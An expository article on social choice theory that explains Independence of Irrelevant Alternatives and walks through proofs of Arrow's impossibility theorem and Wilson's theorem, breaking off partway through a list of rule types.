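# Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and impossibility theorems in social choice

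## What the independence condition says and what it does not

Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA) is a condition in social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies rules for combining many people's preferences into one collective ranking. It requires that a rule's collective ranking of any two alternatives depend only on how individuals rank those two. It became famous when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can satisfy it together with a few other conditions that look modest.

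IIA is the hardest of Arrow's conditions to grasp. The political theorists Brian Barry and Russell Hardin remarked that "one cannot easily intuit what it means or why it matters" (quoted in Mackie 2003, *Democracy Defended*). Several different ideas are also called IIA, and Arrow's own examples mix some of them.

### Alternatives, profiles and orderings

Arrow's framework starts with a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite list of people. The alternatives may be candidates, policies or, in welfare economics, whole distributions of income and work. Each person has an ordering of the alternatives, which is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Complete means that the person can compare any two alternatives, with ties allowed. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

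A profile lists every individual's ordering of the alternatives. Three alternatives can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). A social welfare function assigns a social ordering to every profile in its domain. "Society prefers x to y" means that x is above y in this social ordering.

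The rule uses only people's rankings, with no information about how strongly they prefer one option to another, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. It must also work for many preference profiles, since people choose the rule before they know what everyone's preferences will be.

### Condorcet's cycle

An obvious way to build a social ordering is to let the majority decide each pair of alternatives. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the resulting majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C as follows.

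| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. Transitivity would require A to beat C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer a particular other one, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

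In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow began with this example, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the alternatives, and asked whether another method could avoid the problem. His theorem shows that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), later work has made the connection explicit by showing that a rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions must turn some profile into a contradictory cycle. D'Antoni showed this for strict rankings, and Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, for rankings with ties.

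### Arrow's conditions

Modern presentations of the theorem usually list five conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every logically possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering, so never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: no individual is a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference is also society's, whatever the others prefer.
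- IIA: if two profiles agree on how everyone ranks x and y, the social ranking of x and y is the same in both.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people. The proof starts with a group that can decide how society ranks a pair of alternatives, then finds smaller and smaller groups that can do the same, until one person is left.

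Arrow's 1950 paper used two other conditions instead of weak Pareto. Positive association requires that if x rises in some people's rankings and nothing else changes, x stays socially preferred to every alternative it was already preferred to. A strong form of non-imposition requires that for any x and y, society strictly prefers x to y in at least one profile. Arrow derived weak Pareto from these two conditions and IIA. If society prefers x to y in some profile and x then moves to the top of everyone's ranking, positive association keeps x socially preferred to y. Everyone now prefers x to y, so IIA implies that society prefers x to y in every other profile where everyone does, wherever they rank the third alternative. The impossibility proofs also use IIA to extend a result from one profile to many.

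### A comparison between profiles

IIA never constrains a single profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by setting a second profile beside Condorcet's.

| Voter | Condorcet's profile | Second profile | A against C, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A above C |
| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C above A |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C above A |

B has moved in every individual ranking, but nobody has changed how they rank A against C. IIA therefore requires the same social ranking of A and C at both profiles. It allows that ranking to be A above C, C above A, or a tie.

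Pairwise majority passes the test, since C beats A by two votes to one at both profiles. The majority results form a cycle at Condorcet's profile and a transitive ordering at the second, with B first, C second and A third. This difference does not affect whether IIA is satisfied, because transitivity is a separate condition.

The same ballots can also be scored with a points method that gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. At Condorcet's profile every alternative gets three points, so A and C tie. At the second profile B gets four, C three and A two, so C ranks above A. The points method therefore violates IIA. A result at a single profile cannot violate IIA on its own, because for any profile and any ordering there is a constant rule that returns that ordering at every profile, and constant rules satisfy IIA.

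The economist Ian Little objected to this kind of requirement soon after Arrow's work appeared. He argued that if tastes change, there may be a new social ordering, but it need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Whether or not he was right, he was objecting to coordination between profiles, which IIA imposes.

IIA also does not require a rule to treat different pairs of alternatives alike, though some people assume it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter, who is rich, and Paul, who is poor. Paul favours a transfer from Peter to himself, and Peter opposes it. In another pair of social states, Peter is poor and Paul is rich, but Paul still favours taking from Peter and Peter still objects. The pattern of preferences is the same, yet IIA allows society to approve the first transfer and reject the second. A stronger condition, neutrality, would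 forbid this because it requires a rule to treat alternatives alike whatever they are.

A shortened formula sometimes called IIA is also too strong. It requires that if the same people find x at least as good as y in two profiles, society must do so in both or in neither. Under this formula, moving from indifference to a strict preference for x does not count as a change. Suppose a society adopts a reform when everyone strictly prefers it, but keeps the status quo when everyone is indifferent. IIA permits this policy, but the shortened formula rules it out.

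Arrow's framework excludes numerical strengths of preference even without IIA because, as Mackie points out, the social welfare function takes only orderings as input. IIA also restricts how the rule may use those orderings, by barring preferences about any third alternative from influencing the comparison of two. "Irrelevant" is a technical label for this third alternative. In the 2000 United States presidential election, for example, Ralph Nader was an irrelevant alternative in the comparison of Al Gore with George W. Bush, even though he was on the ballot.

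### Choosing from a feasible set

Arrow stated IIA in terms of choices. Only some of the conceivable alternatives may be available on a given occasion, and society chooses from this feasible set, S, whatever ranks highest in the social ordering. His version requires that if each person ranks the members of S the same way in two profiles, society chooses the same alternatives from S in both.

Given a social ordering, the choice version and the pairwise version are equivalent. The choice version implies the pairwise version because, when S contains only x and y, the choice from S shows how society ranks them. Conversely, two profiles that agree on S agree on every pair in S, so under the pairwise version their social orderings match throughout S and have the same highest members there. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proves the equivalence even for rules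 that don't produce a full ordering, provided that their strict social preferences never form a cycle.

Both versions hold the set of available alternatives fixed while preferences change. A different principle says that removing a losing candidate should not change the winner. Here the set changes while preferences stay fixed. In a well-known story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner offered apple or blueberry pie orders apple, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. The diner violates this second principle, which theorists of individual choice sometimes also call "independence of irrelevant alternatives." The shared name has caused a good deal of confusion.

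Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, give the two ideas separate names. Independence of infeasible alternatives, the choice version of Arrow's condition, requires the choice from a set to depend only on preferences over that set. Independence of losing alternatives requires that if a smaller set still contains some of the winners from the full set, exactly those winners are chosen from it.

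An example from Arrow shows why the separation matters. Three voters rank four candidates, and a first place earns four points, a second three, a third two and a fourth one. Voters 1 and 2 rank them x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8, y with 7 and w with 5. If y drops out and the remaining candidates are rescored with three, two and one points, x and z tie on 7.

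Arrow used this result to show that IIA is reasonable. But the example changes the set of candidates while keeping the voters' preferences fixed, so it does not breach IIA itself. A breach does occur if all four candidates remain and every voter puts y last. Voters 1 and 2 then rank the candidates x, z, w, y, while voter 3 still ranks them z, w, x, y. No voter has changed how they rank x against z, but the two now tie on 10 points, whereas x led before.

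The points method can satisfy either principle while failing the other, depending on whether officials recount after y drops out. If they keep the original totals, x still wins alone with 10, and removing a loser never changes the winner. But those totals depend on how voters ranked y, so the choice is not independent of infeasible alternatives. If officials recount, y's former position no longer matters, but removing y turns x's win into a tie.

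### The candidate who dies after polling

The best-known argument for IIA comes from the same paper. Arrow considered an election in which a candidate dies after voters submit their rankings. He thought it obvious that society should choose by "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name" and applying the procedure to the names that remain. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate happened to die before or after polling day.

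This story keeps everyone's preferences fixed and changes the feasible set, whereas IIA compares two preference profiles. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, and Holliday and Pacuit list him among several writers who thought the other condition was a principle of consistency between choices from different sets. Man and Takayama similarly argue that Arrow defines independence of infeasible alternatives, while his examples are failures of independence of losing alternatives.

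Holliday and Pacuit doubt that the story supports even the principle about losing candidates. They think it supports, at most, erasing the name and counting again. Once the name is off the ballots, it makes no difference where voters had put it. Every voting rule, including the points method, can follow this procedure, so on this reading the story excludes no rule.

Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took the contrary view in a 1991 article defending Arrow. Holliday and Pacuit associate two ideas with that article. One is to count everyone who might conceivably hold the office as an alternative, and to treat the names on the ballot as the feasible set. The irrelevant preferences are then preferences about people who never stood. Holliday and Pacuit reply that a voting method has no access to such preferences, because it can only use what is on the ballots.

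The other idea is that Arrow had in mind a version of IIA for elections with different candidates. If voters rank x and y the same way in two elections, society must rank x and y the same way in both, even when one election has a candidate that the other lacks. This version does fit the story. Holliday and Pacuit prove, again for rules without cycles, that it holds exactly when taking the best survivor from the original social ranking always gives the same result as erasing the dead candidate's name from the ballots and recomputing the result.

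Both sides can find support in Arrow's text. He introduced the condition by saying that a choice should not depend on "the very existence of alternatives outside the given set", which sounds like a claim about removing candidates. But he soon explained that the requirement of a social ordering applies when the set of alternatives varies and preferences stay fixed, while IIA applies when the set is fixed and preferences vary. So he understood the distinction, whatever he meant by the story. His proof relies only on the formal condition, so if Hansson is right, Arrow loses an argument for accepting IIA but the theorem still holds.

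### Rules that satisfy independence

IIA is consistent, and rules that satisfy it are easy to find. The simplest returns a fixed strict ranking whatever people prefer. Arrow compared such a rule to the Platonic belief in a social good that exists independently of anyone's desires. Copying one person's ranking also satisfies IIA, as does pairwise majority. These three rules and the points method all accept every possible profile of three or more people. The points method fails only IIA, and each of the other three fails exactly one of Arrow's other conditions.

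| Rule | IIA | Social ordering | Weak Pareto | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strict ranking | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Copy one person's ranking | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pairwise majority | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Points by position | no | yes | yes | yes |

Majority rule fails Arrow's requirements only because it can produce Condorcet's cycle. The entry for dictatorship depends on how the rule treats the dictator's ties, because a dictator in Arrow's sense controls society's ranking only where he or she has a strict preference. A rule could follow the dictator's strict preferences and settle the dictator's ties by counting everyone else's points. That rule would be dictatorial but would violate IIA. A rule that copies the dictator's whole ranking, including ties, satisfies IIA.

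### Three readings of "IIA alone"

Whether IIA can produce an impossibility "alone" depends on which other assumptions the word still allows. The cases below settle the question for each of three readings of the word.

By itself, IIA restricts which rules are allowed but does not lead to an impossibility. A rule that always returns the same ranking, a rule that copies one voter's ranking, and pairwise majority all satisfy it.

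A more demanding reading keeps Arrow's framework of unrestricted domain, a social ordering, at least three alternatives and finitely many people. Condorcet's cycle then rules out pairwise majority. The fixed ranking and the copied ranking still satisfy the conditions, so there is no contradiction. In 1972 Robert Wilson removed the Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem and largely determined which other rules remain. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (Mossel 2009) describes exactly which rules satisfy IIA and transitivity when society need not respect unanimous preferences.

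People may also mean that IIA is the one condition of Arrow's to give up. This is a judgement, and it has prominent supporters. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls IIA "unjustifiably stringent". *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) suggests that the lesson of Arrow's theorem is plausibly that IIA is too strong, and adds that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies it. The points method shows that giving up IIA completely is enough to escape the theorem, but weakening it may not be. Holliday and Pacuit also reject IIA, but they find that their milder replacement escapes Arrow-like results only if they also relax the requirement of a social ordering.

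## Arrow's theorem: how decisive groups spread and shrink

The standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses two lemmas about groups that can settle social comparisons. The field expansion lemma shows that a group that can settle one pair of alternatives when everyone else is opposed can settle every pair. The group contraction lemma shows that any such group with two or more members contains a smaller group with the same power. Weak Pareto gives this power to the whole population, and applying the contraction lemma repeatedly leads to a single person who has it, a dictator.

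Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, credits this approach to the 1963 edition of Arrow's book and to Amartya Sen's work from 1970 and 1979. Most later proofs take the same approach. Arrow had to restate his theorem in 1963 because Julian Blau had pointed out in 1957 that the original statement was incorrect.

The proof below assumes at least three alternatives, finitely many people, and a social welfare function that has an unrestricted domain and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. It does not assume non-dictatorship, since it aims to show that a dictator exists.

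### Decisive and almost decisive groups

A group is decisive over (x, y) if society prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does. It is almost decisive over (x, y) if society prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does and everyone else prefers y to x. The pairs are ordered, so power over (x, y) is the power to put x above y, not y above x.

Every decisive group is also almost decisive, because it wins whatever outsiders prefer, including when they all oppose it. The converse can fail, because extra support for an alternative may make it lose. Suppose three people compare x and y by minority rule, under which the smaller side wins unless all three agree. If one person prefers x to y and the other two prefer y to x, x wins, so that person is almost decisive over (x, y). But if one opponent switches to preferring x, the other becomes the minority and y wins, so the first person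 is not decisive.

Arrow's original condition of positive association rules out this possibility and, as Cato notes, makes the two kinds of power equivalent. The 1963 version of the theorem lacks this condition, so its proof must start with the weaker power and derive the stronger one.

### Field expansion

Let G be a group that is almost decisive over (x, y), and let z be any third alternative. Two moves extend G's power to new pairs. Replacing the losing alternative, y, with z gives (x, z), and replacing the winning alternative, x, with z gives (z, y).

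To replace the loser, we start with any profile P in which every member of G prefers x to z. Everyone else may rank x and z in any way. We then construct a second profile Q as follows, with any further alternatives ranked below these three.

| People | Ranking at Q |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x, y, z |
| Everyone else | y first, then x and z in the order that each person has them at P |

At Q, everyone in G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Since G is almost decisive over (x, y), society prefers x to y. Everyone prefers y to z, so by weak Pareto society does too. By transitivity, society prefers x to z.

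Each person ranks x against z the same way at P as at Q, so IIA requires society to prefer x to z at P as well. P could be any profile at which everyone in G prefers x to z, so G is decisive over (x, z). This is stronger than being almost decisive, as G was over (x, y).

To replace the winner, take any profile P at which every member of G prefers z to y, and construct Q differently.

| People | Ranking at Q |
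|---|---|
| Members of G | z, x, y |
| Everyone else | z and y in the order that each person has them at P, then x |

At Q, everyone prefers z to x, so society does too. G's power over (x, y) means society prefers x to y, so by transitivity it prefers z to y. Everyone ranks z and y the same way at P as at Q, so by IIA society also prefers z to y at P. G is therefore decisive over (z, y).

A group that is decisive over a pair is also almost decisive over it, so these moves can be repeated to show that the group is decisive over every ordered pair.

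| Pair to reach | Moves |
|---|---|
| (x, z) | (x, y) → (x, z) |
| (z, y) | (x, y) → (z, y) |
| (y, z) | (x, y) → (x, z) → (y, z) |
| (z, x) | (x, y) → (z, y) → (z, x) |
| (x, y), with full decisiveness | (x, y) → (x, z) → (x, y) |
| (y, x) | (x, y) → (x, z) → (y, z) → (y, x) |
| (a, b), sharing no member with (x, y) | (x, y) → (x, b) → (a, b) |

The fifth row shows why a third alternative matters even when the question concerns only x and y. The proof uses z to show that a group that is almost decisive over (x, y) is also decisive over that pair.

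Starr and Moon (2010), in their lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem*, use a single profile to extend G's power from (x, y) to (a, b), a pair that shares no member with the first. Members of G rank the alternatives in the order a, x, y, b. Everyone else prefers a to x, y to x and y to b, and may rank a and b in either order. Weak Pareto puts a above x and y above b, and G's power puts x above y, so a must be above b. Starr and Moon also ask whether the steps through (y, z) and (y, x) are necessary. Those steps are not needed to make G decisive over (x, y), but they establish its power over the reversed pair, (y, x).

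Each line of the argument for replacing the loser depends on one assumption.

| Line | What licenses it |
|---|---|
| The rule must rank the alternatives at Q | Unrestricted domain |
| Society prefers x to y at Q | G is almost decisive over (x, y) |
| Society prefers y to z at Q | Weak Pareto |
| Society prefers x to z at Q | Transitivity |
| Society prefers x to z at P | IIA |

Replacing the winner uses the same assumptions, with the alternatives relabelled. Starr and Moon list non-dictatorship among the lemma's assumptions, but their proof never uses it. The lemma does not require a finite population either. It uses transitivity only for strict preferences, so it holds under weaker assumptions than the contraction lemma.

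### Group contraction

Let G be a decisive group with at least two members. Split it into two non-empty parts, G1 and G2, and consider this profile.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | x, y, z |
| G2 | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

These are the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of the individual voters. If G is the whole population, the last row is empty and the argument still works.

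All of G prefer y to z, so society does too. The social ordering must also compare x with z. There are two possibilities.

Suppose society prefers x to z. Only the members of G1 share that preference, since everyone else, including G2, prefers z to x. By IIA, society prefers x to z at every profile with this division over x and z, so G1 is almost decisive over (x, z). By field expansion, G1 is decisive over every pair.

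Otherwise society ranks z at least as high as x. Society prefers y to z, so it must also prefer y to x. Only G2 prefers y to x, so by IIA G2 is almost decisive over (y, x), and by field expansion it is decisive over every pair.

In both cases a smaller group inside G is decisive. The proof does not identify which one, because that depends on how the particular rule compares x with z.

| Line | What licenses it |
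|---|---|
| The rule must rank the alternatives at this profile | Unrestricted domain |
| Society prefers y to z | G is decisive |
| Either x is above z, or z is at least as high as x | Completeness |
| If z is at least as high as x, then y is above x | Transitivity, including ties |
| The part that prevailed is almost decisive over its pair | IIA |
| That part is decisive over every pair | Field expansion lemma |

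This proof does not use weak Pareto, although the field expansion lemma relies on it. Transitivity must now hold across a tie, because the proof infers that society ranks y above x from the fact that it ranks y above z and z level with x. If social ties need not be transitive, this inference fails, and the lemma proved here can fail too.

Starr and Moon do not have to deal with ties because they allow only strict rankings, both for individuals and for society. Goldman (1998), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, which reproduces Sen's 1970 proof, allows ties and uses completeness to handle them. Goldman starts from the smallest group that is almost decisive over at least one pair, and takes one person, J, out of it. At a profile like the one above, a strict social preference in one direction would make the rest of the group almost decisive without J, which is impossible because no smaller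 group is almost decisive. Completeness leaves only the opposite preference or a tie, and in either case transitivity makes J almost decisive alone, so the smallest group must have only one member.

The tie never occurs under Arrow's conditions. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* proves that if every individual has a strict preference between two alternatives, so does society. Suppose society ties x and y at such a profile. If z is immediately below y in everyone's ranking, weak Pareto puts y above z, and since x is tied with y, x is above z too. If z is immediately above y in everyone's ranking, the same reasoning puts z above x. But z is next to y in both cases, so each individual ranks x and z the same way in both. IIA then requires society to do the same, which is a contradiction. The tie case in the contraction proof is therefore empty, but a proof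 that allows social ties has to cover it or rule it out.

### From the whole population to one person

The group containing everyone is decisive by weak Pareto. By the contraction lemma, any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Because the population is finite, applying the lemma repeatedly must end with a decisive group of one. That person is a dictator, so non-dictatorship contradicts the other conditions.

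Splitting the decisive group as evenly as possible each time would reduce it from a million people to one in at most 20 rounds. With infinitely many people, the process might never finish.

In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) notes that the theorem assumes at least two people, but not infinitely many, and at least three social states. He suggests that these assumptions are fairly realistic.

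### The argument with three voters

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are ranking three projects for their town: a clinic, a library and a park. Their rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except, perhaps, non-dictatorship. The three together are decisive, and we can split them into two groups: Ana alone, and Ben and Cara.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park |
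| Ben | library | park | clinic |
| Cara | library | park | clinic |

All three prefer the library to the park, so the rule must put the library above the park. It must also compare the clinic with the park. If it puts the clinic higher, Ana has prevailed over the other two, and field expansion makes her a dictator.

Suppose it puts the park higher. The social ranking is then library, park, clinic, so Ben and Cara have put the library above the clinic against Ana's opposition. By IIA, they can do so whenever the three divide this way over those two projects, and by field expansion Ben and Cara are jointly decisive over every pair.

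The next round splits Ben from Cara, and Ana takes the ranking of the outsiders.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | clinic | library | park |
| Cara | library | park | clinic |
| Ana | park | clinic | library |

Ben and Cara both prefer the library to the park, so the rule must rank the library above the park despite Ana's objection. The rule must again compare the clinic with the park. If it puts the clinic higher, Ben has prevailed alone and is a dictator. If it puts the park higher, the library must rank above the clinic by transitivity. Ana and Ben both prefer the clinic to the library, so Cara has prevailed alone.

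Suppose it is Cara. So far she has prevailed in only one comparison, the library against the clinic, but field expansion gives her the others. Replacing the winner, the library, with the park makes her decisive for the park over the clinic. Now let her rank the projects park, clinic, library, while Ana and Ben rank them clinic, library, park. Because Cara is decisive for the park over the clinic, the rule puts the park above the clinic. All three prefer the clinic to the library, so the rule must also put the park above the library, although Ana and Ben both prefer the library. By IIA, moving the clinic in anyone's ranking does not change this result.

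Majority rule avoids this result by giving up transitivity. Under majority rule, any two of the three voters are decisive. In the second profile, the library beats the park and the park beats the clinic, but the clinic beats the library because Ana and Ben vote for it. Transitivity would require the library to beat the clinic, and without that requirement Cara gains no power.

### The two jobs of independence

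Under IIA, the social ranking of two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two. The prover can therefore place a third alternative wherever it is useful in the individual rankings, and a social ranking of the pair derived at one profile holds at every profile where each individual ranks the pair the same way.

The proof of the field expansion lemma depends on being able to move an alternative. At profile P, members of G prefer x to z, but the others may disagree, so weak Pareto does not apply to that pair. The alternative y may be anywhere in people's rankings. The prover moves it to where everyone ranks it above z and G can make society rank x above it. Goldman writes at this step that "the relative positioning of y is irrelevant."

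The contraction lemma has to generalise from a single profile, because being almost decisive is a claim about every profile at which people divide in a certain way over a pair. Without IIA, a group's victory at one profile establishes very little about the others. Under the points method, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the library gets five points at Ana, Ben and Cara's first profile, and the clinic and park get two each. The library therefore ranks above the clinic, as Ben and Cara prefer, despite Ana's opposition.

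Now suppose Ben and Cara rank the projects library, clinic, park, and Ana ranks them clinic, park, library. Ben and Cara still prefer the library to the clinic, and Ana still prefers the clinic, but the library and the clinic now tie at four points each. Ben and Cara's earlier victory depended on where people ranked the park, so it did not make them decisive for the library over the clinic. Field expansion needs a decisive group to start from, so the proof stops applying to the points method at this step.

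The proof also uses weak Pareto and transitivity. Weak Pareto makes the group of all voters decisive, which gives the proof its first decisive group. In each step of field expansion, weak Pareto also supplies one strict social preference, and transitivity combines it with a preference over a pair the group already controls to produce a new strict social preference. IIA does not guarantee any strict social preferences, even together with transitivity. The null rule, which declares all alternatives tied at every profile, satisfies both conditions, yet no group is decisive over any pair.

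### Separate functions that have to fit together

The lemmas hold for the same structural reason. IIA splits the rule into separate functions, one for each pair of alternatives, and transitivity requires the outputs of these functions to form a consistent ranking at every profile.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, proves Arrow's theorem using strict individual rankings of three alternatives. Each ranking is written as three yes-or-no answers: whether x is above y, whether y is above z and whether z is above x. Six of the eight possible combinations are rankings, and the other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. A rule that satisfies IIA has one function for each question, which takes each person's answer to that question and returns the group's answer. The rule fails if some profile makes all three functions return yes or all three return no.

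When three people rank three alternatives, there are 6³ = 216 profiles, and a rule can assign any of six rankings to each, so there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ possible rules. Under IIA, a rule consists of three functions, one for each pair of alternatives. Each function has eight possible inputs, which leaves 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations. Weak Pareto fixes the output for the two unanimous inputs of each function, which reduces the number to 2¹⁸, or 262,144.

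The functions must then match to avoid cycles. Suppose the members of a group G rank y last and everyone else ranks it first. Society cannot rank y between x and z. If it put x above y and y above z, for example, everyone could put z above x without changing any comparison with y, because x and z are next to each other in every individual ranking. IIA would keep x above y and y above z, but weak Pareto would put z above x, creating a cycle.

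So if G can put x above y against everyone else, it can also put z above y. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that the same groups prevail on every pair, a property called neutrality. IIA alone does not imply neutrality, but IIA, weak Pareto and transitivity together do, at least where individual preferences are strict.

Neutrality leaves only eight possible rules for three people. When one person disagrees with the other two, society must choose one side, so each rule is determined by which people can override the other two.

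| Who prevails alone against the other two | Number of rules | What the rule does | Does it produce a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | Follows the majority | Yes, at Condorcet's profile |
| All three people | 1 | Follows the minority unless all agree | Yes, at Condorcet's profile |
| Exactly two people | 3 | Reverses the third person's preference unless all agree | Yes |
| Exactly one person | 3 | Copies that person's ranking | No |

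To see how the third type fails, suppose Ana and Ben can each prevail alone but Cara cannot. From best to worst, Ana ranks the alternatives y, z, x, Ben ranks them z, x, y, and Cara ranks them z, y, x. Only Ben prefers x to y, so x is above y in the social ranking. Only Ana prefers y to z, so y is above z. All three prefer z to x, so z is above x, which creates a cycle.

A dictatorship always produces a consistent ranking because the function for every pair copies the same person, whose own ranking is consistent. Under the other rules, the functions draw on different people for different pairs, so some profile makes their results inconsistent.

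Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, attributes the impossibility to this loss of information. Arrow's framework assumes that voters have transitive preferences, but a rule that satisfies IIA cannot distinguish these from cyclic ones, because each of its pairwise functions uses only the voters' preferences between two alternatives. This is an interpretation of the theorem, but the fact that the rule splits into pairwise functions supports it. The points method, by contrast, can use a voter's whole ranking, including the fact that it is consistent.

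D'Antoni's general proof extends the search for cycles to any number of people. A group is winning if it prevails when everyone else opposes it. Let G be a winning group that contains no smaller winning group. If G has one member who is not a dictator, some other winning group excludes that person. There is then a profile in which each of these two groups wins one comparison and a unanimous preference completes the cycle.

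If G has more than one member, it can be split into two parts. Neither part wins alone, so the people outside each part must win when they oppose it. The winning groups therefore include G itself, the people outside G together with one part, and the people outside G together with the other part. In the profile from the contraction lemma, each of these three groups wins one comparison, and the results form a cycle. D'Antoni's proof derives this cycle from the assumption that no smaller group has power, whereas the contraction lemma infers that a smaller group must have it.

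The proof includes a procedure for finding a profile that produces a cycle. For majority rule among seven people, it returns a profile in which three people rank y > z > x, two rank x > z > y, one ranks z > x > y and one ranks x > y > z. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by four votes to three.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* extends the proof to rankings with ties and strengthens the conclusion. A cycle among three alternatives could still leave a fourth ranked above them all as a clear winner. The paper shows that for every non-dictatorial rule satisfying IIA and weak Pareto on an unrestricted domain, some profile produces a single cycle through all the alternatives, so none of them can be ranked first, second or last.

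### Proofs that start from a pivotal voter

Other proofs look for a single influential voter from the start. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, traces the idea to Salvador Barberá, who replaced the decisive voter with a pivotal voter. This shortened the search for an influential voter but made it harder to prove that the voter is a dictator. Geanakoplos simplifies both steps with an "extremely pivotal" voter, who can move an alternative from the bottom of the social ranking to the top by changing only their own ranking.

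The first of Geanakoplos's proofs uses the fact that if everyone ranks y either first or last, society must also rank it first or last. The proof starts with a profile at which everyone ranks y last, so by weak Pareto society does too. It then moves y to the top of each person's ranking, one person at a time. At every stage y must be at the top or the bottom of the social ranking, and by the end it is at the top. Some person's move must therefore make y jump from bottom to top, and that person is called the extremely pivotal voter.

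This voter controls every comparison that does not involve y. Take any profile where the voter prefers x to z, and change only the position of y. The people who moved before the pivotal voter now rank y first, those who had yet to move rank it last, and the pivotal voter places it between x and z. Everyone ranks x against y as they did just before the jump, when society had y at the bottom, so society ranks x above y. Everyone ranks y against z as they did just after the jump, when society had y at the top, so society ranks y above z. By transitivity, society ranks x above z, and because only y moved, IIA implies the same ranking at the original profile.

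The proof must still cover comparisons that involve y. Repeating the procedure with z as the moving alternative identifies a voter who controls all comparisons that don't involve z, including x against y. But the original pivotal voter changed society's ranking of x and y while nobody else's preferences changed, so the two voters must be the same person, who is a dictator.

This proof also uses IIA in both ways, to let y move freely and to carry the social rankings from just before and just after the jump over to other profiles. Cato distinguishes the approaches by the power each starts with. A pivotal voter has influence over a particular pair at a particular profile, whereas a decisive voter has power over a pair at every profile.

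Cato also shows that a proof using decisive groups need not begin with field expansion. In proofs based on Ken-Ichi Inada's 1954 work, he compares the smallest group with power over (x, z) and the smallest with power over (z, y). If the people in both groups rank x above z and z above y, society must do the same, and must therefore rank x above y. The overlap between the groups thus has power over (x, y). Cato first proves that this overlap contains exactly one person, and then that this person has power over every pair.

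### Machine-checked proofs

Several researchers have checked versions of the theorem with proof assistants, which are programs that verify every logical step. Wiedijk's *Formalizing Arrow's theorem* uses Mizar. Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* uses Lean to check a short pivotal-voter proof that Ning Neil Yu published in 2012.

In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow used the proof assistant Isabelle to check two of Geanakoplos's proofs. The checked version of the first took about six pages, compared with one and a half in the original. Nipkow found no errors in it, though two statements needed more detailed arguments. The second proof relies on neutrality, and published versions had left out some cases. Nipkow had to deal separately with pairs that share an alternative in opposite positions, such as (x, y) and (y, z). The logician Richard Routley had claimed decades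 earlier that the standard proofs of Arrow's theorem were invalid, but the checked proofs show that any such gaps can be filled.

Gammie's *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* checks the proof from Sen's 1970 book, also in Isabelle. The main complication in the field expansion part was formalising Sen's appeal to IIA. A written proof can just say "by independence", but Gammie had to construct the second profile in full, with a ranking of every alternative for every person. He then had to prove that each ranking is complete and transitive, and that each person ranks the relevant pair as before.

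Much of the work comes from handling the outsiders' preferences between x and z, which can be anything, including a tie. The new profile has to copy these preferences from the old one while moving y. Gammie built one such profile for replacing the loser, which he called "just tedious" to construct, and another for replacing the winner. He then used further lemmas to chain the moves together. To prove that an almost decisive individual exists, he built a third profile, which he describes as essentially an encoding of Condorcet's paradox.

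## Wilson's theorem: what independence leaves without the Pareto condition

All the proofs above rely on weak Pareto. In 1972 Robert Wilson dropped it, kept IIA and the rest of Arrow's framework, and asked which social welfare functions remain.

Wilson's impossibility theorem adds one mild condition, non-imposition. For any x and y, society must rank x at least as high as y at some profile, so no pair has a strict social ranking that stays the same whatever people prefer. A rule that satisfies IIA and non-imposition is always one of three kinds:

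- the null rule, which ties everything
- a dictatorship
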